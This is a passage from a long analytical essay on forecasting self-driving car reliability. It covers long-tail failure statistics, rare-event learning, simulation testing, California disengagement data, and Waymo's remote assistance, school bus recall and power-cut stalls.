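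The probability that kind i occurs exactly once in T miles is λᵢT exp(−λᵢT). Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, which equals T × R(T). The residual failure rate is therefore approximately the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by T. Koopman's second car would have encountered about 990 kinds exactly once in its billion miles. Dividing 990 by a billion gives the correct rate of one failure per 1.01 million miles. An engineer could have calculated this from the log without knowing that 100,000 kinds existed.

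If the power law holds, the log also gives an estimate of α, roughly the share of observed kinds of problem that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a fleet has met 400 kinds of problem in 10 million miles, 200 of them only once. Its residual failure rate is about 200 per 10 million miles, or one per 50,000 miles, and α is about 0.5. To reach one failure per 500,000 miles, the fleet would need about a billion miles of driving.

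This method has practical difficulties. The company must keep counting each kind of situation after fixing it, even though the car no longer fails there. Small counts are unreliable, since a count of 25 could easily have been 20 or 30 by chance. Projecting α several nines ahead assumes that the unseen part of the tail has the same shape as the part already seen.

The hardest problem is deciding which incidents count as the same kind. If an engineer files every incident at a construction site under "construction", few kinds will appear only once. If the engineer instead treats each arrangement of cones and workers as a separate kind, almost none will appear twice, and testing will seem to have barely helped. Incidents should count as the same kind if a repair for one also works for the others, so applying the formula well requires knowing how far repairs generalize.

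*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to machine learning by counting situations with too few examples as well as those with none. This makes sense because a system can rarely learn anything reliably from one example.

### When repairs fail, spread or go out of date

The formula assumes that every repair works perfectly, affects nothing else and lasts forever. Relaxing each assumption affects the results differently, and some of these effects matter far more than others.

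Repairs that sometimes fail are a much smaller problem than repairs that can never work. If each attempt works half the time and the engineers try again after the next failure, the company needs twice as many miles to reach any given failure rate, but each additional nine still multiplies the required miles by the same factor. If 1% of the original failures come from situations that no amount of retraining corrects, however, the failure rate can't fall by more than a factor of 100, or two nines. Koopman's observation that retraining sometimes fails to change a car's behaviour is therefore worrying mainly if further attempts would fail too.

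The side effects of repairs matter more as a system improves. After a billion miles, a typical repair removes a failure that happens about once in a billion miles. Suppose the repair also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a fault that appears once per million miles. Until somebody finds that fault, the repair's expected harm equals its benefit. Engineers working on the fifth or sixth nine of reliability must therefore check each change far more carefully than they did for the first.

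Testing in simulation doesn't remove the difficulty of rare situations. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) cites the "pesticide paradox", which is that debugging software until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs those tests can find. The software may still fail in situations that differ only slightly from the tests.

Repairs that generalize can help a great deal. Suppose the 100,000 kinds of surprise facing Koopman's second car fall into 100 families of 1,000, and a repair for one member works for the whole family. Each family then turns up once per 100 million miles, and the second car becomes as easy to fix as the first.

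With a power-law tail, if every repair covers a family of 100 kinds of similar frequency, the effect is the same as driving 100 times as many miles. At α = 0.5 this adds one nine, but the next one still takes 100 times the miles. The curve becomes steeper only if repairs cover larger families as the kinds get rarer. For example, if kinds that are 100 times rarer belonged to families ten times as large, each nine would take 10 times the miles instead of 100. This could happen if very rare situations were mostly new combinations of a few familiar elements, such as Koopman's pedestrian and stop sign, and the system learned to handle those elements in any combination.

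A changing world has the opposite effect. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw when researchers assembled many of the datasets used to train object detectors. A detector trained on those datasets would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian, although a scooter moves much faster. If such situations come and go over about ten years, only the last ten years of driving count, and the failure rate stops falling at roughly the level that ten years of driving can achieve. A larger fleet lowers that level because it drives more miles in those ten years.

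Expanding to a new city introduces new kinds of situations all at once. Koopman's examples from his own experience include parking chairs, which residents put in the street to reserve a space, and the "Pittsburgh Left", in which a driver turns left in front of oncoming traffic just as the light turns green. A company's failures per mile may rise when it enters a new city, even while its software improves. Its experience from earlier cities still helps with whatever the cities have in common.

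A car can also avoid some failures that nobody has fixed if it detects that a situation is unfamiliar and slows down or requests help. Detecting 90% of unfamiliar situations in time would add a nine of reliability, the same gain as a hundredfold increase in miles at α = 0.5. Koopman argued in 2018 that cars would need this ability. He has since pointed out that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so a car may not detect that it needs help.

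Finally, R(T) counts all failures equally. Abrecht and colleagues observe that risk depends on severity as well as frequency, so a rare but deadly situation can matter as much as a common minor one. A company that has fixed 99% of its failures may have removed much less than 99% of the danger.

### Learning from rare events

R(T) also assumes that one encounter with a situation is enough to fix it. This is realistic when an engineer writes a new rule, but a neural network learns from many examples at once, and a single rare example may have almost no effect on it.

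Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that rarity makes safety slow to measure and safe behaviour slow to learn. Measurement is slow because a fleet needs to drive hundreds of millions of miles to meet enough dangerous events. Learning is slow because of how networks are trained. A network processes a batch of examples, estimates which adjustment to its parameters would improve its performance, and makes a small change in that direction. If only one example in a million involves danger, the other 999,999 contain no useful information about how to handle it, but each still pushes the parameters slightly. These pushes cancel out on average but not within any single batch, so they obscure the small useful signal from the dangerous example.

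Liu and Feng compare this ordinary estimate with one that uses only the dangerous examples. Both are right on average, but under their assumptions the ordinary estimate has at least a million times the variance, so it would need at least a million times as many examples to be as precise. They describe the variance as growing "exponentially" with rarity, but they define rarity as a logarithm, so an event that is ten times rarer produces only ten times the variance.

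The theorem assumes that ordinary and dangerous examples each change the network's parameters by about the same amount. Liu and Feng say that this is most plausible early in training, when the parameters are still close to random. If dangerous examples change them more, the penalty is smaller. Liu and Feng also report that the imbalance between common and rare cases in driving often exceeds a million to one, whereas existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle less than a thousand to one. The imbalance grows as cars get safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

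Liu and Feng also argue that the shape of the distribution "is not essential". They attribute the difficulty to the rarity of dangerous events and the vast number of variables in a driving scene, each of which makes the other problem worse. In an earlier preprint, Liu and Feng (2022), they called this combination the root cause of the long-tail challenge. Koopman's second car partly supports them, because all its surprises are equally common and it still barely improves in a billion miles. It struggles because its surprises are both rare and numerous, since a single kind of surprise at one per 100 billion miles would hardly matter. But forecasting a date, unlike explaining why training is difficult, requires knowing the shape of the tail, which determines whether the next nine takes 10 times the miles or 10,000.

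Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) reach a more pessimistic result in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. Both work for Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology to carmakers. They point out that common situations often have several correct responses. A driver might reasonably change lanes or stay put, but the training data record only what one driver did. They argue that the network therefore keeps receiving contradictory examples of common situations, even after it has learned all there is to know about them, and that these examples interfere with what it is learning about rare ones.

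Suppose a rare case makes up a fraction p of the examples. After T training steps, its signal has grown in proportion to pT, while the noise has grown only as the square root of T. The signal stands out once T reaches about 1/p², apart from a factor that depends on the dimension of the inputs. The network first encounters the case much earlier, after about 1/p steps. A case that is ten times rarer therefore takes 100 times as much training to learn, and ten times as many examples of that case.

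At α = 0.5, drive-fail-fix needs 100 times as much data to gain the next nine of reliability, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's network needs 10,000 times as much. With a heavier tail, at α = 0.8, the factor is 100,000 for drive-fail-fix and 10 billion for the network.

Their proof concerns a network with one hidden layer and artificial data, in which 90% of the examples are of a single common type with a randomly chosen label. They conjecture that deep networks do even worse but don't prove it. The result applies to training on data as it comes. Engineers can avoid much of the noise by finding the rare examples and showing them to the network more often, the remedy that Liu and Feng's theorem suggests.

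Mobileye has built a version of that remedy for developing its own driving systems. On the day the argument appeared, Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) announced Meteor, a tool that looks for groups of related failures in recorded driving, and Genario, which simulates variations of them. The company has a commercial reason to argue that collecting more data isn't enough, but that doesn't make the mathematics wrong. It published no measurements of how much the tools reduce failures.

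### Do broader training and simulation flatten the tail?

Human drivers are the best evidence that a driver doesn't need to meet every rare situation in advance. Liu and Feng note that most people learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, and they suggest that models trained on large amounts of text and images might be able to use similar general knowledge when driving. A model that has learned what a flood is from news photographs may not need to encounter one on the road first. On this view, future systems won't improve through a cycle of driving, failing and being fixed, and mileage is the wrong measure of their experience.

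Experiments on artificial data only partly support this view. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied neural networks on data built from layers of rules, with some features much rarer than others. Although these networks can generalize, unlike Hutter's memorizing program, their error in classifying examples eventually fell at the rate Hutter's formula gives, after a long initial phase. But when the networks predicted the next item in a sequence, as language models do, the rarity of features did not affect the long-run rate at which error fell.

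The second result is encouraging because it shows that a heavy tail need not control how fast a system improves, though such a system may still improve slowly. Error in the prediction task followed a power law even when all the rules were equally common, so something other than rarity was already slowing improvement.

Simulation can help by making rare events happen more often. The University of Michigan (2023) reported that Liu, Feng and their colleagues had trained virtual vehicles to create dangerous situations for a self-driving car on a test track, and that this made testing thousands of times faster. If a system learned as much from simulated miles as from real ones, a thousandfold increase in miles would cut failures about thirtyfold at α = 0.5 and about a thousandfold when α is near 0. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation "only tests things you have thought of".

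Generative AI may weaken that objection by producing scenes no engineer had in mind. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, kept a vehicle in a photograph unchanged and used an image generator to replace its surroundings with fog, glare, snow and other conditions. They steered the generator towards images that would confuse an object detector. Even so, only 6.58% of the generated images caused a detection failure, which would match five of the 76 car images they compared with the original. The study shows that a generator can find weaknesses, but they did not test whether training on the images made a car safer. Koopman expects generated data to help with unusual combinations of ordinary things but doubts it will be enough.

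Recordings from ordinary cars are another source of rare events. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) converted dashcam videos of road works in 17 US cities into 4,244 simulated scenes and tested several planners on about half of them. A planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car should go. These planners had all been trained on ordinary driving data, and the simulator gave them the exact position of every object, so their mistakes weren't caused by failures to detect objects.

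Planners that relied entirely on machine learning scored between 18 and 33 out of 100, while a planner built from hand-written rules scored 53. The best result, 57.5, came from adding a rule-based safety mechanism to the learned planner that had scored 33. A general rule such as staying clear of obstacles applies to every arrangement of cones, including ones nobody has seen before, so it can fix many situations at once. But even the best planners often failed to change lanes where the road works required it.

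These were small planners trained on driving logs, so their poor scores are weak evidence about the large models that optimists have in mind. None of these studies tracks one system's failure rate through a large increase in training, which would be needed to tell a one-off gain from a steeper curve. Mobileye designed Meteor to find failures that recur, and it excludes "black swan" events, combinations of rare conditions so unusual that they will probably never happen again. No system can train on those events in advance, so a car that meets one must rely on general understanding, stop safely or ask a person for help.

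## What could demonstrations and test miles tell a forecaster?

A company that keeps a careful log of incidents can estimate how often its cars will meet something new. Outsiders had no such logs between 2015 and 2022, but they did have demonstration rides, totals of test miles and crashes, and the disengagement reports that companies filed in California.

### A perfect ride in 2014

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy recalled riding around Palo Alto in a car from the project that later became Waymo, in "2014 or something like that." The drive was perfect, and he concluded that driverless cars were very close.

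A perfect ride is weak evidence for that conclusion. If a car fails on average λ times per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is exp(−λn). A car that fails once every 100 miles would complete a 20-mile ride without a failure 82% of the time, and a car that fails once every million miles would almost always do so. A passenger would usually see the same perfect ride in both cars, although one is 10,000 times more reliable. The ride is strong evidence against a very bad car, since one that fails every five miles would finish without a failure only about 2% of the time.

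Statisticians often report the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time. That rate is about 3 divided by the number of miles driven, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. After 20 miles without a failure, a forecaster can be 95% confident only that the car fails less than about once every seven miles. After 1,000 miles without a failure, the limit is about one failure every 333 miles.

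By 2010, Google's cars had completed ten 100-mile routes, or 1,000 miles in total. American drivers have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles, so even 1,000 miles without a failure could not rule out a car that failed about 1,600 times as often as people crash. The evidence was weaker still if the team attempted any route more than once, because the failed attempts count too.

Karpathy now says he is "very unimpressed by demos", especially when someone has prepared one to show him. He notes that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, 28 years before his ride.

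He thinks of the work after a demonstration as a march of nines, each taking the same effort, and guesses that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. A forecaster who used that pace in 2014 would have made a fairly good forecast. Suppose the car he rode in failed about once every 100 miles, or on one of every ten 10-mile trips. Matching the human rate of reported crashes would have taken 3.7 more nines, or six to nine years at Tesla's pace, which puts the date between 2020 and 2023. But nobody knew the pace in 2014, and nobody could have learned the starting point from one ride. If the car failed once every 1,000 miles instead, the date would be about two years earlier.

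### How many miles would prove safety?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the American research institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers.

Their simplest case assumes that the cars never have a fatal crash during the test. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the probability of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. For 95% confidence, Rⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so

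n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (n = ln(0.05)/ln(R), where R, the chance of driving a mile without a death, is 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

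A car as safe as a human driver would usually fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. It would cause about three deaths on average over that distance, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. A car that was 20% safer would pass only about 9% of the time, and a car ten times safer would pass about 75% of the time. The 275 million miles are therefore a minimum, and a developer who expects to beat human drivers by a modest margin needs a longer test that allows for some deaths.

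Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes far more than 275 million miles because the expected numbers of deaths are so similar. In 275 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3.0 deaths and the safer car about 2.4, a difference that chance easily hides. In 11 billion miles, the expected numbers are about 124 and 99, and chance typically moves each count by only ten or eleven. Kalra and Paddock found that a developer would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95% confidence. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

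More common kinds of failure require far fewer miles:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of showing a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

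When the study appeared, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes. Four were serious enough to report to the state, a rate of about 308 per 100 million miles. The rate for human drivers was 190, or 382 after adding an estimate for unreported crashes. The cars therefore looked roughly as safe as people. But a trained driver sat in each one, ready to take over, so an outsider could not tell how the computer would have done alone.

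Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before selling their cars. Their claim is about proving that a car is safe, and a forecaster can make a reasonable estimate without proof. Their calculation does show why claims about safety in 2016 or 2017 rested mostly on judgement. They also assumed that the car would not change, but a company would replace its software many times during a 12.5-year test. Old miles are good evidence about new software only if the updates made nothing worse.

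Kalra and Paddock made this argument about small fleets, but it is still cited now that fleets have grown. Schneier cited it in *AI vs. Human Drivers* in December 2025, when discussing whether driverless cars should spread faster. Waymo's cars have since passed 200 million miles without a driver, which is more than the table's figure for injuries (161 million) but less than its figure for deaths (275 million).

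### Making rare events common

Developers can shorten a test by making dangerous events more common. Feng, Liu and their colleagues at the University of Michigan did this with virtual vehicles, using a method called dense reinforcement learning. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), they removed the long stretches of their driving data in which everyone behaved as expected and trained the virtual drivers on the dangerous moments that remained, such as another driver running a red light.

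A test full of reckless drivers will overstate a car's crash rate unless the testers correct for it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a correction called importance sampling. Suppose that on real roads another driver cuts in recklessly once per 100,000 miles, and the test car crashes in one of every ten such cases. Its true crash rate is one per million miles, so the testers would need about 30 million miles to see 30 crashes. If the virtual drivers cut in 1,000 times as often, the testers see 30 crashes in 30,000 miles. They then count each as a thousandth of a crash to get the correct rate.

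The correction becomes harder on a long drive through heavy traffic. Each altered manoeuvre has its own weight, the weights multiply, and a few extreme products can dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng noted in 2022 that this problem had limited most earlier methods to short scenes with few other vehicles. Changing the traffic only at critical moments leaves far fewer weights to multiply.

The university's headline puts the saving at a factor of one thousand, but its article says the method cuts test miles by 99.99%, a factor of ten thousand. At those rates, RAND's 11 billion miles would fall to between 1.1 million and 11 million, which a company could drive.

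Liu, Yan and colleagues tried their version on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In simulation it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It also failed several of 14 basic driving exercises (it passed six according to the paper's abstract, and eight according to the main text). The simulation revealed faults that Autoware's developers hadn't known about, including unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which they then corrected.

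However, the correction depends on an accurate model of ordinary traffic. The testers must know how often each event happens on real roads to weight it correctly, and an event missing from the model gets no weight. The researchers used 11,701 recorded examples for the exercise in which another car cuts in. By the same rule of three, a kind of cut-in that never appears in those records could still make up one in 3,900 real cut-ins. The wider simulation covered city streets in normal weather.

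The method can therefore discover unknown failures among known kinds of road user. For example, it can show that a car mishandles a particular combination of a cyclist, a van and a roundabout, even if no one thought of that combination. But it can't generate a kind of road user that is missing from its model, such as an electric scooter before the first ones appeared. So it speeds up measurement of only the part of the residual failure rate R(T) that comes from situations the model can generate.

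Focusing on dangerous behaviour also risks neglecting ordinary driving. Liu, Yan and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They added the 14 basic exercises partly for this reason. But ordinary conditions also account for nearly all driving, so unusual situations may still be dangerous.

Tools that search for failures in simulation came too late for most of the forecasts. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) describes a survey in which Anthony Corso and colleagues at Stanford and NASA compared nine available tools. Seven only looked for any example of a failure, and only one of the nine estimated how probable failures were. Corso explained that in a city "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash". A forecaster needs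 to know how often such situations arise.

### California's disengagement reports

Unlike demonstrations, the disengagement reports seemed to provide a yearly number for each company's driving on public roads. Each report covers the twelve months to the end of November. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), each report lists the date, place and cause of every disengagement and the monthly mileage of each car.

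In the table below, Waymo's figures for 2017 and 2018 come from Waymo (2019). Its figures for 2016 and 2019 are the best rates by any company in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which doesn't name the company, though it was almost certainly Waymo. The first two Cruise entries each cover a single month and come from IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Cruise's 2017 figure comes from The Robot Report, and its 2018 figure from *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), which used the reports to estimate how often cars would need a remote operator. Cruise's 2019 figure comes from The Verge Today's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, and both companies' 2020 figures come from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. For 2021, Waymo's figure is calculated from the rate in TechYes'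 *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021*, and Cruise's comes from Inside Autonomous Vehicles. Cruise's 2022 figure is calculated from the totals in EnSilica's *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved*.

| Year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Change | Cruise, miles per disengagement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | No figure | | Under 2 (June) | |
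| 2016 | About 5,100 | | Over 333 (September) | |
| 2017 | 5,595 | 1.1 times | 1,214 | |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 2.0 times | 5,205 | 4.3 times |
| 2019 | About 13,200 | 1.2 times | 12,221 | 2.3 times |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 2.3 times | 28,520 | 2.3 times |
| 2021 | About 7,900 | 0.3 times | About 41,700 | 1.5 times |
| 2022 | About 17,000 | 2.2 times | About 95,900 | 2.3 times |

Cruise seems to have improved by a roughly constant factor each year. From 2017 to 2022 its figure grew by a factor of 2.4 a year on average, or one nine every 2.6 years, which is close to Karpathy's guess for Tesla. Waymo's figure, by contrast, grew by a factor of about 1.55 a year until 2020, then fell by almost three quarters in a single year, and in 2022 it was still below its 2020 level.

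Cruise's figure also rose nearly eightfold between 2019 and 2022, faster than its mileage can easily explain. The company reported 831,040 test miles in 2019 and 863,111 in 2022, and if the years between were similar, its total California test mileage only about tripled. Under drive-fail-fix with a power-law tail, the failure rate can't fall faster than total miles grow. Either Cruise's repairs carried over to many situations at once, much of the improvement came from simulation and other driving, or the company changed how it counted. The public figures don't show which explanation is right.

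### What a forecaster would have predicted from 2017

Consider a forecaster in early 2018 who had Waymo's figure of 5,595 miles and wanted to know when it would reach 526,000, the human distance between reported crashes. The figure had to grow 94-fold. The date depends on the assumed rate of improvement:

| Yearly improvement | Where the rate comes from | Date for 526,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 times | Waymo, 2016 to 2017 | About 2069 |
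| 1.55 times | Waymo's average, 2016 to 2020 | About 2027 |
| 1.97 times | Waymo, 2017 to 2018 | About 2024 |
| 2.4 times | Cruise's average, 2017 to 2022 | About 2022 |

Only the first rate was available at the time. One more annual report would have moved the forecast from 2069 to 2024.

The target is as doubtful as the trend, because a disengagement isn't a crash. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports a study of the filings up to January 2017, which found one accident for every 178 disengagements. If one in 178 of Waymo's disengagements in 2017 would have become a crash, its cars would already have averaged almost a million miles between crashes, about twice as far as human drivers. But the cars in the study had safety drivers who took over to prevent crashes, so the ratio probably understates how many would have happened without them.

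A forecast from these data should therefore have ranged from "already" to 2069. Waymo's decisions fit neither threshold. It began running cars without a driver in Chandler in November 2017, when its California figure was 5,595, and opened the service to the public in 2020, when the figure was about 30,000, still far below 526,000. The reports gave no basis for predicting when a car could drive anywhere, because they covered only the California roads that each company chose to test on.

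### What caused the disengagements?

The reports could still have helped a forecaster gauge the shape of the tail if they had shown whether failures were mostly repeats or mostly new. But according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), California never set standard categories for causes, so each group of researchers devised its own. One analysis of reports from 2017 to 2021, summarized in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, traced disengagements before crashes to human error, system failure, surrounding vehicles and problems with the road. These categories are too broad to show whether a situation was new or a repeat.

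Researchers learned more by separating the disengagements that safety drivers initiated from those the system initiated. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) found that safety drivers initiated about half of Waymo's disengagements in a sample from 2014 to 2016, and the system initiated the rest. A later survey found that automatic disengagements became less frequent as companies gained experience, while the rate of manual ones stayed high. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* interprets this as a continuing lack of trust in the technology. If so, the disengagement rate partly measures how nervous the safety drivers were, and a company could improve it by telling them to wait longer before taking over.

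### Why the figures misled

Companies had considerable freedom over what they reported. Some California rules count only certain safety-relevant disengagements, and the companies decided which of their own cars' disengagements were relevant. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses a broader definition that covers any event that ends automated driving. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, a post on Brad Templeton's blog 4brad, calls disengagements a "messy statistic" because teams report different things and some disengagements matter much more than others.

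A system's design also affects the count. Bryant Walker Smith, a professor at the University of South Carolina, told IEEE Spectrum that he would want to know whether Waymo's cars could have handled a problem by pulling over instead of handing back control. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* adds that a company may change the threshold at which its system disengages, so the count can rise or fall even if the driving doesn't get better or worse.

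Routes affected the figure even more. When Waymo's figure fell sharply in 2021, the company had moved much more of its testing into San Francisco, which the research firm IDTechEx called "a crucible of fire" in comments carried by Inside Autonomous Vehicles. Waymo also attributed the rise in disengagements to a new vehicle, according to TechYes. The company was testing on harder streets shortly before offering rides on them, but a forecaster who followed only the figure would have concluded that it had lost more than two years of progress. A company could also have improved its figure by staying on easy roads.

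Some of the numbers also rest on very few events. Cruise's cars drove less than five miles in June 2015, so its large improvement over the next year is measured from a handful of disengagements. EnSilica reports that Cruise's best figure, for 2022, is based on nine disengagements, eight of which Cruise blamed on other drivers. With so few events, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50,000 to 210,000 miles per disengagement.

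The companies said the reports were a poor guide. In early 2020 Waymo wrote that the measure gave no "relevant insights" into its system, and Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use, according to Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020). Both companies also advertised good figures. Waymo had celebrated a 50% fall in its disengagement rate in 2019, and a year after Vogt's complaint Cruise announced it had averaged "only one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles".

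Later events support the complaint. In 2022 Cruise's figure was more than five times Waymo's, but Waymo, not Cruise, went on to serve about a dozen cities.

Waymo published better evidence in 2020. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* covers 6.1 million miles in the area where the company ran its driverless service. It counts every contact between a Waymo car and anything else, however minor. For each disengagement, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the safety driver had not intervened, and added any simulated contacts to the count. This comes much closer to measuring the computer's driving alone, although the result depends on how realistically the simulation predicts other people's reactions. The 6.1 million miles were enough to be informative about crashes, but were less than a tenth of the 65 million that RAND's method requires to show a 20% improvement.

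## What did rare situations do to driverless services once they opened?

Waymo opened its service to the public in 2020 with a few million miles of evidence, far too little to show how its cars would cope with rare situations. A taxi service can open without that evidence because its software doesn't have to handle everything. The company can keep its cars away from some situations, program them to stop in others, and pay people to help with the rest. From 2025 on, as Waymo's fleet grew into the thousands, each of these safeguards failed in public at least once.

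### How a service opens before the work is finished

Regulators and companies extend a service's operating domain in steps. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) authorized Waymo to run driverless cars in more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo then asked a second regulator to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* dates Waymo's first freeway rides to November 2025, five years after its public service began.

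Waymo can keep its whole fleet off a road by changing the maps its cars carry. A detailed map can also help a car tell a permanent stop sign from one in a road worker's hand, although Koopman warns that maps can contain errors and that some places have no maps.

A car that still cannot resolve a situation can stop. Waymo (2024) explained that its cars sometimes stop even after a person has given advice, and that staff may have to come and drive them away. Stopping protects the passengers, but a taxi stopped in a traffic lane can block a fire engine.

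### Remote assistance

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is one person for about 43 cars. Kelly's goal is one person for 100,000 cars, more than 2,000 times as many.

These figures imply that the computer must do nearly all the driving. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride even if they were never idle, while driving four million miles at 25 miles per hour takes 160,000 hours. But the time staff spend is a poor measure of how much they matter, because the cars request their help at the hardest moments.

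Waymo says that its remote staff never drive the cars. A company representative quoted by Futurism wrote that the staff provide advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, some American staff can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a lane, but Waymo said they had done so only in training. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends the company, compares the staff to air traffic controllers and contrasts them with workers at the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide, who do operate cars remotely.

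In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman considers Waymo's wording evasive. A person who gives the car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving, whoever controls the wheel. He notes that such an answer contributed to a reported Waymo mishap. The car can reject advice, but this offers little protection because it requests help when its own sensors have failed to identify the colour.

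In his 2026 essay on edge cases, Koopman sets four conditions for remote assistance to work:

- The car must recognize that it needs help.
- The assistant must understand the scene, including what happened before the call. A live picture of a pedestrian on the ground doesn't show whether the car hit them, and a "road closed" sign may be a quarter of a mile back.
- The assistant must have enough time, perhaps tens of seconds, and enough control over the car to solve the problem.
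- The company must keep the assistants' own mistakes rare through training and monitoring, because the car often can't catch them.

Waymo (2025) reported that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its programme, visited a site for several days and found that the programme followed industry best practice. That finding is evidence about training and procedures, but it doesn't show how often the assistants are right or how often a car should have called them and didn't.

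Politicians have been more interested in where the remote staff work. After Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo was the only one with assistants overseas, about half of them in the Philippines. The specialists who deal with the police and collisions are based in the United States.

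Koopman argues that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of his four conditions. That is nearly true by definition, since any mistake a car makes alone can count as a failure to request help. The conditions still help sort Waymo's failures of 2025 and 2026, because in most of them the cars confidently did the wrong thing, while in one they requested help all at once.

### School buses

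American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the lights go off. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, began investigating Waymo in response to a media report that one of its cars had come out of a side street and driven past a stopped bus.

Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 cars. The company had designed its software to avoid getting in the way of buses. This did no harm for a long time, until a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to get out of its way.

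The first known case came on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus. Engineers found the fault in October after noticing a rise in such cases, and the new software reached every car by November 17. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The fix didn't end the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo believed its cars were by then better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired article reporting that a school district had tried, unsuccessfully, to help train the cars to stop for buses. He suspects the fault lies in systems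 that learn the whole driving task in one piece, but the filing describes a more specific fault, a conflict between two things the software was supposed to do.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The Austin district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made major improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holiday, but it also covers most of two school terms, so it is some evidence that later repairs worked where the first did not.

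### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars recognized the situation but stalled in the streets. In a post quoted by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation from a person. SFist, a local news site, reported that so many cars sent requests at once that the staff couldn't keep up.

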